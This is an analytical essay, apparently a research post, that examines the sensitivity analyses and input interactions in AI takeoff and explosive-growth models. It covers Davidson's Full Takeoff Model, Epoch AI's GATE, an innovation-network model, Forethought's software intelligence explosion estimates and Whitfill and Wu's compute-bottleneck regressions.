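Here ρ (rho) is negative and sets how easily tasks substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 gives an elasticity of about 0.67 and an exponent of 3, so automating half of all tasks raises output between twofold and eightfold. The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of GDP.

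A rough calculation with human investment alone gives a takeoff of about eight years. Further delays in the full model lengthen this to about 12 years, and AI automation then shortens it to about five.

### The parameter sweep

For each input, Davidson chose a "conservative" value that slows takeoff and an "aggressive" value that speeds it up. He moved one input from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the others fixed, and compared the results. His summary links to a list of these values but doesn't include them. He considers anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible for the gap.

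He concludes that the most important inputs for takeoff speed are, in order:

1. the AGI training requirement;
2. the effective-compute gap;
3. the penalty for running research in parallel (λ);
4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy;
6. how strongly the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back research;
7. how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run.

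The summary gives this ranking without effect sizes, so a reader can't tell whether the second input matters almost as much as the first or only half as much. The ranking also applies only to takeoff speed. A slower takeoff can make AGI arrive earlier, so the gap's "conservative" and "aggressive" labels would have to be swapped in a sweep of AGI dates.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the parameter importance analysis as "superficial". Epoch AI, a research organisation, coded the model and ran the simulations, so the description comes from people who knew how much work had gone into the sweep.

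In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft warns that effects measured with all other inputs at their defaults can mislead, and asks for the effect of each input averaged over the possible values of the others. The reviewer also asks for the averaged effect of each pair of inputs, and for the correlation between each input and takeoff speed across the Monte Carlo runs. The correlations would have taken almost no extra work, since they need only the inputs and outputs of runs that Epoch AI had to carry out anyway.

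### Ten thousand runs

The Monte Carlo simulation has 10,000 runs. For most inputs, Davidson put half of the probability between the conservative value and the best guess and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. For the AGI training requirement, he used the *Bio Anchors* distribution, raised by one order of magnitude because AGI is a more demanding target. He also cut the probability that training needs more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

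Davidson correlates some of the inputs in the Monte Carlo simulation. The growth rates of different kinds of AI investment are strongly correlated, because he expects spending on all of them to rise together. The training requirement for AGI has a medium correlation with the gap between that requirement and the one for AI that can automate 20% of tasks. If AGI needs an especially compute-intensive form of training, the weaker systems probably don't, which widens the gap. The training requirement also has a medium correlation with investment growth, because if AGI takes less compute to train, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster.

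Davidson then rejected draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. For each rejected draw, the program kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs. This rule lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The median takeoff in the Monte Carlo simulation lasts about three years, compared with five in the best-guess run. Davidson attributes about one year of the difference to the smaller gap and the other to the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the general economy.

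He also repeated the simulation with a training requirement whose median is about 10^31 FLOP:

| Percentile | Takeoff in years, main simulation | Takeoff in years, lower requirement | Full automation possible, main simulation | Full automation possible, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

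*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page of the model's website, also reports that AI could automate the whole economy before 2100 in 89% of the main runs. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test in 74% of them.

Epoch AI describes the second simulation as the same as the first except for the distribution of the training requirement. It is therefore another one-at-a-time change, but to a distribution instead of a single value. Its advantage over the sweep is that every other input still varies. If the correlations and the rejection rule stayed in place, as this description suggests, a lower training requirement also brings smaller gaps and faster investment. The drop from 2.9 to 1.7 years would then include those indirect effects, which the sweep leaves out.

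The drop is much smaller if the clock starts when AI could automate 20% of AI research instead of 20% of the economy. The median then falls only from 4.3 to 3.7 years, and the 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7 years. The top-ranked input shortens the median takeoff by 41% on one measure and by 14% on the other. (The percentages are calculations from the published medians.)

### The dates as history

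The dates are forecasts from 2023. The main simulation gave a 1% chance of full automation by late 2025, and that date has passed without it. The median of 2043 was early for the time, ten years before the *Bio Anchors* median of 2053. The difference came from larger training budgets, AI speeding up research, and the use of spare computing power to let AI systems think for longer.

Lower training requirements bring the dates forward further. In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo entered a requirement based on his own median of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and also reduced the gap, reasoning that a lower requirement goes with a smaller gap. The model then projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024, 32% in 2026 and everything by mid-2028, in a runaway acceleration. The three training requirements therefore put full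 automation in the early 2040s, the early 2030s and the late 2020s, though the requirement was not the only input that changed.

Newer or less cautious values for software progress also give earlier dates. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for training AGI doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements in specific domains gave one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also speed up takeoff. This shift can be added to the shift from a lower training requirement only if the two effects are independent, and changing each input separately can't show whether they are.

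### Evidence of interactions in the published runs

Davidson and Epoch AI did run the model at several different combinations of inputs. To measure how much AI automation matters, they repeated five scenarios with its effects switched off. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the takeoff times, and the last column divides one by the other:

| Scenario | Years with AI automation | Years without | Speed-up (calculated) |
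|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5× |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8× |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1× |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3× |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7× |

The report summarises these results as an overall speed-up of about 2.5 times, but the last column ranges from 1.7 to 4.5, so automation does not have the same proportional effect in every scenario. In the first two rows, takeoff is slower in the short scenario than in the medium one without automation, but faster with it. Taking logarithms cannot remove this reversal, so a sweep around the medium scenario cannot describe the other scenarios correctly.

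The scenarios differ in more than one input, so the table does not show which inputs are responsible. The model's equations suggest at least two pairs of inputs.

### Training requirement and effective-compute gap

The training requirement limits the gap more tightly than the distance from the largest existing training run would suggest. The 1% mark lies one and a half gaps below the AGI training requirement, and Davidson rejects draws in which existing AI has already passed it. With the largest training run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the gap in orders of magnitude must satisfy approximately

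gap < [log₁₀(training requirement) − 24.5] / 1.5.

At 10^36 FLOP the limit is 7.7 orders of magnitude, slightly below the top of his plausible range. At 10^31 it is 4.3, and at Kokotajlo's 3 × 10^29 it is 3.3. A sweep that lowers the requirement to 3 × 10^29 and keeps the gap at its best guess of four would therefore run a case that the Monte Carlo simulation excludes. (These limits follow from Davidson's rules, but he does not report them.)

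The requirement also affects how fast AI developers cross the gap. They can enlarge the biggest training run very quickly by giving it a larger share of the world's chips, but only until that share reaches its cap. Davidson estimated that the share could grow by three to four orders of magnitude when he wrote, and that by 2030 it could grow by only one or two more. If AGI is easy to train, takeoff begins early, when most of this growth is still possible.

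His rates for human investment alone are enough to trace the consequence. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share of chips is rising, and by 0.4 afterwards, so the rising share contributes 0.3. With room for one order of magnitude, the share rises for 3.3 years, during which effective compute grows by 2.3 orders of magnitude. If the gap is four, the remaining 1.7 take another 4.2 years. The same calculation for other combinations gives the following illustrative takeoff times, without AI automation:

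| Gap | Later takeoff, room for 1 order of magnitude | Earlier takeoff, room for 3 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 7.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

From the baseline of 7.5 years, starting early shortens takeoff by 1.8 years, and narrowing the gap from four to two shortens it by 4.6 years. Adding these reductions would give a takeoff of 1.1 years, but making both changes gives 2.9 years. Starting early saves no time when the gap is two, because developers cross the smaller gap before the share reaches its cap whether or not they start early.

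In this calculation, the sweep overstates the combined effect. It can also understate how much someone would learn about takeoff from finding out the training requirement. Davidson expects a low requirement to come with a small gap, so learning that AGI is easy to train would shorten the expected takeoff through the gap as well. The sweep misses this because it holds the gap at four. A single number for the requirement's importance therefore can't measure both its effect with the gap fixed and how much learning it would change the expected takeoff.

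### Substitutability and the share of tasks automated

The formula for unlimited AI labour contains another interaction, because the substitutability ρ appears in the exponent and the automated share x in the base. Even the logarithm of the result is a product of the two:

ln(maximum speed-up) = (1 − 1/ρ) × ln[1 / (1 − x)].

In Davidson's example, AI may already have automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of the economy. The next table, calculated from his formula, compares automating 20% and 40% of research tasks at his best guess for ρ and at two other values chosen for illustration.

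| ρ | Maximum research speed-up at 20% automated | At 40% automated |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6× | 2.8× |
| −0.5 (best guess) | 2.0× | 4.6× |
| −0.25 | 3.1× | 12.9× |

If AI has automated 20% of research tasks, moving ρ from −1 to −0.25 about doubles the maximum speed-up. At 40%, the same change multiplies the maximum by more than four, and at 75% by 64. The actual speed-up is smaller because the number of AI systems is limited, and compute for experiments may also limit software research. Still, high substitutability increases the speed-up more when AI has automated a larger share of tasks.

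This connects the fifth input in the ranking, how much easier research is to automate, with the sixth, how much the remaining tasks hold research back. The best-guess run seems to give research only a slight advantage, since Davidson lists a larger one as a reason the simulated takeoffs are faster. The sweep of the sixth input therefore starts close to the 20% column, where ρ matters less. If research is much easier to automate, the sixth input could matter considerably more than its rank indicates. We would need more runs to find out how much more, because the formula gives the speed-up of research at one moment, while the duration of takeoff depends on the whole path.

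### How far to trust the ranking

The second simulation is good evidence that the training requirement ranks near the top for takeoff measured in the general economy. Lowering its distribution by five orders of magnitude shortened the median by 41% while every other input varied. The case for ranking the gap second rests on the sweep and on the model's structure, in which the gap is the distance developers have to cover. This case is strong but depends on a range from a tenfold to a hundred-millionfold increase in effective compute.

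The order of the third to seventh inputs is much less certain. Besides the interaction just described, varying the third and fourth inputs one at a time can contradict the historical record. During steady growth, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research input, and past data fix this ratio at about 1.25 without fixing λ and β separately. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that assuming a stronger parallelisation penalty (a lower λ) raises the estimated returns by exactly enough to compensate. A sweep that lowered λ without this correction would imply slower past software progress than actually occurred, so part of λ's apparent importance would come from contradicting the data used to fit the model.

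The ranking can be used to choose which inputs to discuss first, and Davidson mostly uses it that way. It doesn't justify fixing the inputs outside the top seven at their best guesses. An input that has little effect when takeoff takes about five years could still have a large effect in a run where AI research is automated early.

### How far to trust the three-year median

The Monte Carlo simulation avoids the parameter sweep's main weakness because it varies all the inputs together and excludes impossible combinations. Its problems are the choice of input distributions, the treatment of unfinished runs, and the equations.

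Davidson thinks he probably set the correlations too high, which makes extreme outcomes too common. But no input can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values, which has the opposite effect. He doesn't estimate which error is larger.

The published percentiles for takeoff time also leave out the 11% of runs in which full automation does not become possible by 2100, many of which are probably slow. If all of them were slower than every run that was counted, the median would rise only from 2.9 to about 3.5 years, but the 80th percentile, at the slow end of the distribution, would rise from 7.6 to 12.5 years. (Both adjusted figures are calculated from the published percentiles, with interpolation for the median.)

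The gap is a larger source of doubt. Davidson arrives at four orders of magnitude by weighing evidence from language models, which suggests about five, against comparisons of brain size and intelligence, which suggest about two. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that several of these figures are lower bounds, because they ignore how unevenly AI performs across kinds of work. A lower bound of two is consistent with a lower bound of five, so the analyst should use the larger figure instead of one in between. If the reviewer is right, the simulation centres on a gap that is too small and its takeoffs are too fast.

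The reviewer also objects that the equations leave out an interaction between algorithms and scale. The model multiplies software efficiency by computing power, which implies that a better algorithm gives the same proportional benefit at any scale. The reviewer cites a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol in which the advantage of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, over an older design grows with the size of the training run. If that trend is extrapolated, the advantage grows about 150-fold between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. An extrapolation over twelve orders of magnitude from one pair of architectures is weak evidence for that number. But the model has no term for the effect, so neither the sweep nor the simulation can reveal it.

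Davidson himself points out that the model also leaves out delays in deploying AI and in moving workers to new tasks, does not treat data as a separate input, and assumes that capabilities improve smoothly. To adjust for these, he uses his judgement to add about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under one year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities, and to make takeoff about 30% longer in general. The median stays at three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widens from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. He describes these probabilities as "still massively in flux".

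## GATE and the innovation-network model: sensitivity in economy-wide growth models

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, investment in AI follows rules that the modeller sets in advance. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) instead calculates the investment path that would be best for consumers over many decades. Changing any input in GATE can therefore change how much the simulated economy invests in AI, so a one-at-a-time sweep combines the input's direct effect with its effect through investment.

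### How GATE links investment, automation and output

*GATE* (2025), the paper that sets out the model, describes a loop:

1. Investment buys computing hardware and pays for research on chips and software, which raises the stock of effective compute. Costs climb steeply if the hardware stock expands quickly.
2. Part of the effective compute goes into training. Above a threshold, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP by default.
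3. The rest runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. Digital and human labour combine with physical capital to produce output.
4. Output pays for consumption and for the next round of investment.

A hypothetical planner with perfect foresight makes all the choices. Each simulated year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, compute hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. These divisions amount to five free choices a year, so the program optimises 800 numbers over 160 years. It reports the first 80 years.

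AI does not do research in GATE. Progress in chips and software instead depends on how much the planner spends on it. Potlogea and Ho (2025) therefore say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as usually described, in which software improves rapidly while the economy grows much more slowly.

### What a sweep measures when investment responds

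Let θ be an input, I*(θ) the best investment path for that input, and y the output of interest. Moving θ from its baseline θ⁰ to θ′ changes y by

[y(θ′, I*(θ⁰)) − y(θ⁰, I*(θ⁰))] + [y(θ′, I*(θ′)) − y(θ′, I*(θ⁰))].

The first bracket is the effect under the old investment plan, and the second is the effect of switching to the new plan. A sweep gives only their sum.

Investment can create an interaction between software and hardware, as an invented example shows. Suppose investing an amount I raises production by (p + q)√I, where p and q measure the contributions of software and hardware. The planner maximises this gain minus I, so the best investment is (p + q)²/4.

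| Inputs | Gain with investment fixed at 1 | Gain with investment re-optimised |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p = 2, q = 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| p = 1, q = 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| p = 2, q = 2 | 4 | 8 |

With investment fixed, the effects of p and q add exactly. When the planner re-optimises investment, each change alone adds 2.5, but both together add 6 rather than 5. The production formula has no interaction between p and q, so the extra 1 comes entirely from the planner's response.

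An analyst could separate the two effects by running GATE once with the baseline plan frozen and once with a new plan. GATE already has an optional setting that does something similar, the "R&D wedge", which makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research. According to the paper's appendix, the program finds the best plan under these mistaken beliefs and then simulates that plan with the true returns, so the wedge changes behaviour but not technology. However, according to Epoch AI's documentation, the wedge also lowers the actual returns, in which case it would again mix the two effects.

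GATE defines its effective-compute gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest existing training run and the AGI requirement, 0.55 by default. This rules out the impossible combinations that Davidson had to reject, but it also means that changing the requirement changes the gap. Raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, the ends of the paper's range, widens the gap from about 4 to 8.4 orders of magnitude. (The widths are calculated from the default fraction and an initial training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.) A sweep of the requirement in GATE therefore measures the combined effect of a higher requirement and a wider gap, while the same sweep in the Full Takeoff Model keeps the gap at four orders of magnitude.

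### Substitution between tasks matters more as automation advances

GATE combines labour on different tasks into a single quantity of effective labour:

T = (∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ).

T_i is the human and digital labour on task i, and ρ is the same substitutability parameter as in Davidson's model. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. The paper allows values from −5, where the scarcest tasks almost entirely determine T, to −0.2. Output is proportional to T^0.65 if physical capital stays fixed.

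Suppose AI has automated a share f of the tasks, and people move to the remaining ones. With unlimited digital labour, T rises by the same factor as in Davidson's simplified formula, [1/(1 − f)]^(1 − 1/ρ). The table shows output as a multiple of output without AI. It also includes a case where digital workers raise the labour on each automated task to only ten times its original level. All values are calculations from GATE's equations with capital fixed, not published simulation results.

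| Share of tasks automated | Labour on automated tasks | ρ = −5 | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | unlimited | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| 50% | unlimited | 1.7 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 90% | unlimited | 6.0 | 45 | 7,900 |
| 50% | tenfold | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | tenfold | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

As in the Full Takeoff Model, the effect of ρ grows with automation. Moving ρ across its whole range changes the maximum output by a factor of 1.4 when 10% of tasks are automated and by a factor of about 1,300 when 90% are. ρ would therefore rank much lower in a sweep that records output early in a simulation than in one that records it later.

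In the last row, ρ has no effect because labour grows equally on every task, so no task is a bottleneck. With 90% of tasks automated, moving everyone to the remaining 10% gives those tasks ten times as many people, and digital workers provide ten times as much labour on the automated tasks. How much ρ matters therefore depends on the amount of digital labour as well as the share of tasks automated, and the planner's investment affects both.

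This makes ρ hard to learn from early experience. GATE starts with about 10% of tasks automated, and at that level strong and weak bottlenecks look much alike. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub adds that ρ may not be constant, because AI that now helps experienced workers might later replace or supervise them. He suspects many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. Running the model with different constant values of ρ would not test this.

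### Published tests of GATE

*GATE* gives ranges for its inputs and encourages readers to run parameter sweeps and other sensitivity tests. Users of the online version can change individual inputs or choose preset bundles, such as all inputs at their 5th or 95th percentiles. But Epoch AI has not published a ranking of the inputs with effect sizes or a global sensitivity analysis alongside the model.

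The closest thing to a ranking of the inputs is in the documentation's FAQ, where Epoch AI names the AGI training requirement, the gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research as the ones that matter most "in our experience". Epoch AI plans a sensitivity analysis to clarify this. The list omits ρ. That could be right if digital labour stays scarce, as in the tenfold case above, but the list can't be checked because it gives no numbers and doesn't specify which output it applies to.

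The default value of one of these four inputs, the returns to software research, is unclear. The documentation gives 1.25, but the exponents in the paper, 0.14 for research spending and 0.32 for the difficulty of finding new ideas, imply 0.44 (the first divided by the second). The difference arises because the paper adjusts the first exponent for the rising price of research inputs but derives the second from the unadjusted value. The two defaults fall on opposite sides of the threshold at r = 1, so anyone running a sweep should first check which one the program uses.

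The other tests appear in Epoch AI's launch announcement *GATE* (2025) and in Potlogea and Ho's follow-up three months later. Potlogea and Ho define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

| Change from the default settings | Reported result |
|---|---|
| None | AI investment starts at 24% of world output; growth can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated |
| Modest returns to hardware and software research | Enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades |
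| Lower ρ | Typically still a large acceleration; no figures |
| R&D wedge of 10 | Initial investment barely changes |
| R&D wedge and investor uncertainty | Initial investment falls to about 15% |
| R&D wedge, investor uncertainty and no movement of workers between tasks | Growth of 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated; explosive growth around full automation |

Under investor uncertainty, the planner initially assigns a 50% probability to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. Automation never stops there in the simulation, so the setting changes only the planner's beliefs. Combined with the R&D wedge, this cuts initial investment by more than a third without changing what AI can eventually do. The published results do not include uncertainty without the wedge, so we can't tell how much of the cut comes from uncertainty alone.

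The last row of the table is the strongest test because it moves several assumptions in the unfavourable direction together. However, the planner becomes certain that full automation is coming once automation passes 30%, so the growth rate at 40% is for an economy whose investors already know this. If they remained unsure for longer, investment might stay lower.

### An untested combination: strict bottlenecks and immobile workers

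Potlogea and Ho lowered ρ in one test and, in another with ρ at its default, stopped workers from moving between tasks. Both changes strengthen the bottleneck from tasks that AI cannot do, so one run should combine them. GATE's equations give a rough estimate of the combined effect.

If people cannot change tasks, the factor for unlimited digital labour falls to [1/(1 − f)]^(−1/ρ). With 40% of tasks automated and capital fixed, the largest possible increase in output is then:

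- 67% at the default ρ of −0.65;
- 31% at ρ = −1.22, which corresponds to the lowest elasticity in the evidence that the GATE paper cites;
- 7% at ρ = −5, the strict end of the paper's range.

These are total gains over an economy without AI, not annual growth rates. If capital grows in proportion to output, the last figure rises to 11%, still less than a single year of growth at 12%. So the 12% growth rate reported for this stage of automation could not last under the strictest bottlenecks that GATE allows. (Potlogea and Ho did not publish this case, and the calculation leaves out population growth.)

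Growth could still be explosive around full automation, because human tasks stop limiting output once AI can do all of them. But GATE assumes by default that AI eventually can. According to the documentation, the dynamics are generally similar if automation stops short of 100%, as long as the achievable share is "sufficiently large", but it doesn't specify how large. With ρ = −5, immobile workers and fixed capital, automating 90% of tasks raises output by at most 35%, so 90% would not be enough in that case.

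A proper search of such combinations is feasible. The documentation lists 35 inputs, so Morris screening with 20 trajectories would take 720 runs, or 12 hours at one minute per run, and the online version responds in real time. The optimiser is a greater obstacle because it may fail to converge at extreme values. According to the paper, users should take particular care with ρ, the gap and the planner's risk aversion. An analyst would have to report where the optimiser failed, since dropping those runs would remove combinations that a robustness test is meant to cover.

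### Is explosive growth robust in GATE?

At launch, Epoch AI called its results preliminary and was still working out how robust they were. Potlogea and Ho later wrote that their "bullish growth findings seem quite robust". The tests published in between show that growth stays high under a few pessimistic settings, including a combination of three. This is useful evidence against the view that any realistic friction would prevent an acceleration. But it doesn't show that the findings are robust across GATE's own input ranges, and the calculation with strict bottlenecks suggests that the growth rate halfway through automation is fragile.

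The investment results give another reason for caution. By default, the planner would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment that Potlogea and Ho use for comparison. They suggest that actual investment may be too low, but also accept that the model may omit something investors can see. Such an omission would affect every sweep, because inputs affect growth partly through the planner's choices. Potlogea and Ho also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

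Their broader conclusion needs less support than a claim of robustness would. They argue that no one should be nearly certain that explosive growth will happen or that it can't. A simulation that produces explosive growth from defensible assumptions is enough to challenge someone who rules it out, unless that person has a good objection to those assumptions.

### Feedback between research sectors

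GATE leaves out AI that does research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models it with an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop, and there is also an economic loop, as in GATE, because higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

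Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" when the growth rate itself keeps rising, while Potlogea and Ho use a threshold of 30% a year. An economy growing steadily at 40% a year would be explosive only by the second definition.

A simplified network with two technologies, invented for illustration, shows why the inputs need testing together. Suppose software and hardware each have returns of 0.7 from their own progress, too low for either to accelerate alone. Let b be the strength of the link from software to hardware research, and c the strength of the link back, both measured on the same scale as the returns. Growth accelerates if

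0.7 + √(b × c) > 1.

With b = c = 0.2, the left side is 0.9. Doubling either b or c alone raises it to 0.98, so a one-at-a-time sweep shows no acceleration. Doubling both raises it to 1.1, and growth explodes. If c is zero, changing b has no effect, because progress in hardware doesn't feed back into software.

An analytical condition of this kind separates the combinations of inputs that produce accelerating growth from those that do not, without depending on a baseline, which is an advantage over any number of simulations. It therefore accounts for the feedback loops and diminishing returns together. It cannot show which side of the boundary the real economy is on, or how soon growth would become fast.

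Davidson and colleagues estimate the timing with a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. This supports their claim that automating AI research could lead to explosive growth with little automation elsewhere. But six years is the result for one scenario, and it would be a robust forecast only if the results stayed similar when the calibrated inputs and the 5% share varied together.

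They also conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. GATE's formula helps to explain this interaction between bottlenecks and the speed of automation. With unlimited digital labour and mobile workers, effective labour grows at (1 − 1/ρ) times the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If that share shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year, effective labour grows at 25% with GATE's default ρ and at 12% with a stricter bottleneck of ρ = −5. Doubling the speed of automation to 20% raises the second figure to 24%, almost cancelling the effect of the stricter bottleneck. These rates are calculated from GATE's equations, not from the innovation-network model.

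## Forethought's estimates and the question of compute bottlenecks

The condition for the innovation network separates growth that accelerates from growth that fades, but it doesn't show how far an acceleration would go. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate how far it would go in software alone in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their result depends on how much further software can improve and on whether researchers can keep making progress without more computing power for experiments.

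### Three inputs and two probabilities

The model starts when AI can do all AI research, and it has three main inputs:

- The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress accelerates as soon as AI takes over the research. The range is 2 to 32.
- The returns to software research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits is how much more efficient software could become on fixed hardware. The range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

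Davidson and Houlden measure the output in years of progress at the recent pace of hardware and software combined. A year of progress is roughly one order of magnitude, so software has 6 to 16 years' worth of progress left before it reaches its limits.

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a probability of about 60% that software alone compresses more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. These probabilities alone don't show which inputs affect the result most.

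The 60% is the probability that three years of progress are compressed into one. This differs from the probability that r exceeds 1, which is 58% if r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over its range. A large initial speed-up can cause that compression even if progress never accelerates afterwards.

The estimate of the distance to the limits has the weakest support. It comes from interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author accepts that the uncertainty is much larger than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would make dramatic explosions more probable. The size of that increase depends on r.

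### Why r matters more when software has further to go

A simplified version of the model shows the interaction. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months before automation and the initial speed-up is eight, so the first doubling afterwards takes about three weeks. Each further doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. As in the Full Takeoff Model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts above 1, progress therefore accelerates only until r has fallen to 1, which happens after software has gained

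distance × (1 − 1/r)

orders of magnitude, where r is the starting value. With r = 1.2 this is one sixth of the distance, and with r = 3.6 it is almost three quarters.

The table gives the years of progress compressed into the first year. These are illustrative calculations, not results from Davidson and Houlden.

| Starting r | 6 orders of magnitude left | 16 orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|---|
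| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 3.6 | 6.0 | 15.7 |

At r = 0.4, the extra room makes no difference because progress slows long before the limits matter. At r = 3.6, it adds almost ten years. In a one-at-a-time sweep from r = 1.2 and a distance of 6, raising either input to the top of its range adds 2.7 years. Adding both effects to the starting value gives 8.7 years, but raising both inputs together gives 15.7.

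High values of r also stop mattering when software has little room left to improve. With 6 orders of magnitude of improvement left and r = 3.6, software gains 5.5 of them in about seven weeks, leaving only 0.5.

The same calculation confirms that years of progress can be compressed into one year even if progress doesn't accelerate. If r starts at exactly 1 and software has 16 orders of magnitude of improvement left, progress slows from the beginning, yet the first year still contains 3.4 years of progress.

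The calculation leaves out the penalty for running research in parallel. Including it would make the rows of the table differ less, because doubling times would change more slowly in either direction.

### Where the values of r come from

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collect the estimates of r that were available before the simulation. They give the most weight to computer vision, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates in four less relevant fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for solvers of logic problems. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers all of these.

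The estimates compare gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. But computing power grew at the same time, and Chan and colleagues point out that this could bias r upwards. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs, so added compute may have contributed more to past progress than the estimates reflect. However, most estimates exclude improvements made after the main training run, which could bias r downwards.

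Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how large the correction for compute could be. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research and labour has one third, the effective returns to labour alone are about a third as large as they would be without the correction. Dividing the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use by three gives about 0.4 to 0.6 (calculated here from the published figures), which is entirely below the threshold. This correction assumes Cobb-Douglas production, and bottlenecks are stricter if the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

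### Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates this elasticity, σ, from the behaviour of AI companies. If σ is below 1 and hardware is fixed, research output has a ceiling, so progress can accelerate without limit only if each advance makes the next one easier to find (a negative β in the equation for idea production).

That condition is very strong, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion without any automation. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible and conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

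The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the listed years add up to only 25. Headcounts include all staff because the source doesn't separate out researchers. Wages come from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

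Research compute is the most roughly estimated variable. A news report put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to every company in every year.

The first regression assumes that research depends on labour and raw compute:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ ln(wage / compute price).

If σ is 2, compute per employee rises by about 2% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies shifted their spending strongly towards it, giving an estimated σ of 2.58. On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes.

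The second regression replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment costs more, so the equation includes training compute:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ ln(wage / compute price) + (1 − σ) ln(training compute).

The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

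Sampling error doesn't explain the conflict. Whitfill and Wu report larger standard errors that also allow for errors in the data. Approximate 95% intervals calculated from these published errors run from 1.3 to 3.9 for the first equation and from −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The intervals don't overlap, and 1 lies between them.

Whitfill and Wu then change the sample or the method, one choice at a time:

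| Change | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

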